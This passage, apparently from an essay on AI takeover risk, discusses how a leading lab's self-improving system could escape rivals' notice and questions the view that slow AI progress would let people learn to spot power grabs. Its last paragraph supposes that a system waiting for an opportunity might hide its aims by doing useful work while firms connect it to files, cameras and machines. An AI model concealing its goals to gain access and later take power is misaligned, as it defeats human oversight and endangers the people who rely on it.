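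Rivals would also have to notice what was happening. Satellites can detect a large new factory, and suppliers may talk about unusual orders, but a system improving its software inside an existing data centre would be much harder to see. Companies with models nearly as good as the leader's might be able to use them for defence without knowing exactly what the leader planned. The Pentagon's quick switch from Claude to competing models suggests that the leading companies' models were close in ability in 2026, at least for its purposes.

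Unwritten knowledge could also protect the leader. Once a system had spent 600 days learning a process, its owner could copy the result to all its suitable machines. Rivals would see the product but not the trials that led to it. They would know that the process could work, as scientists in later nuclear programmes knew that a bomb could, but they might still have to repeat many of the experiments unless they stole the trained model.

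What people did during the delay would also matter. Grace thinks that if AI systems grew powerful slowly, people would gain long experience of dealing with their attempts to take power. This assumes that the systems would make attempts people could recognise. A system waiting for an opportunity might instead do useful work, and firms would have good commercial reasons to connect it to their files, cameras and machines. By the end of the 600 days, its customers could have given it much of the local knowledge it had lacked.
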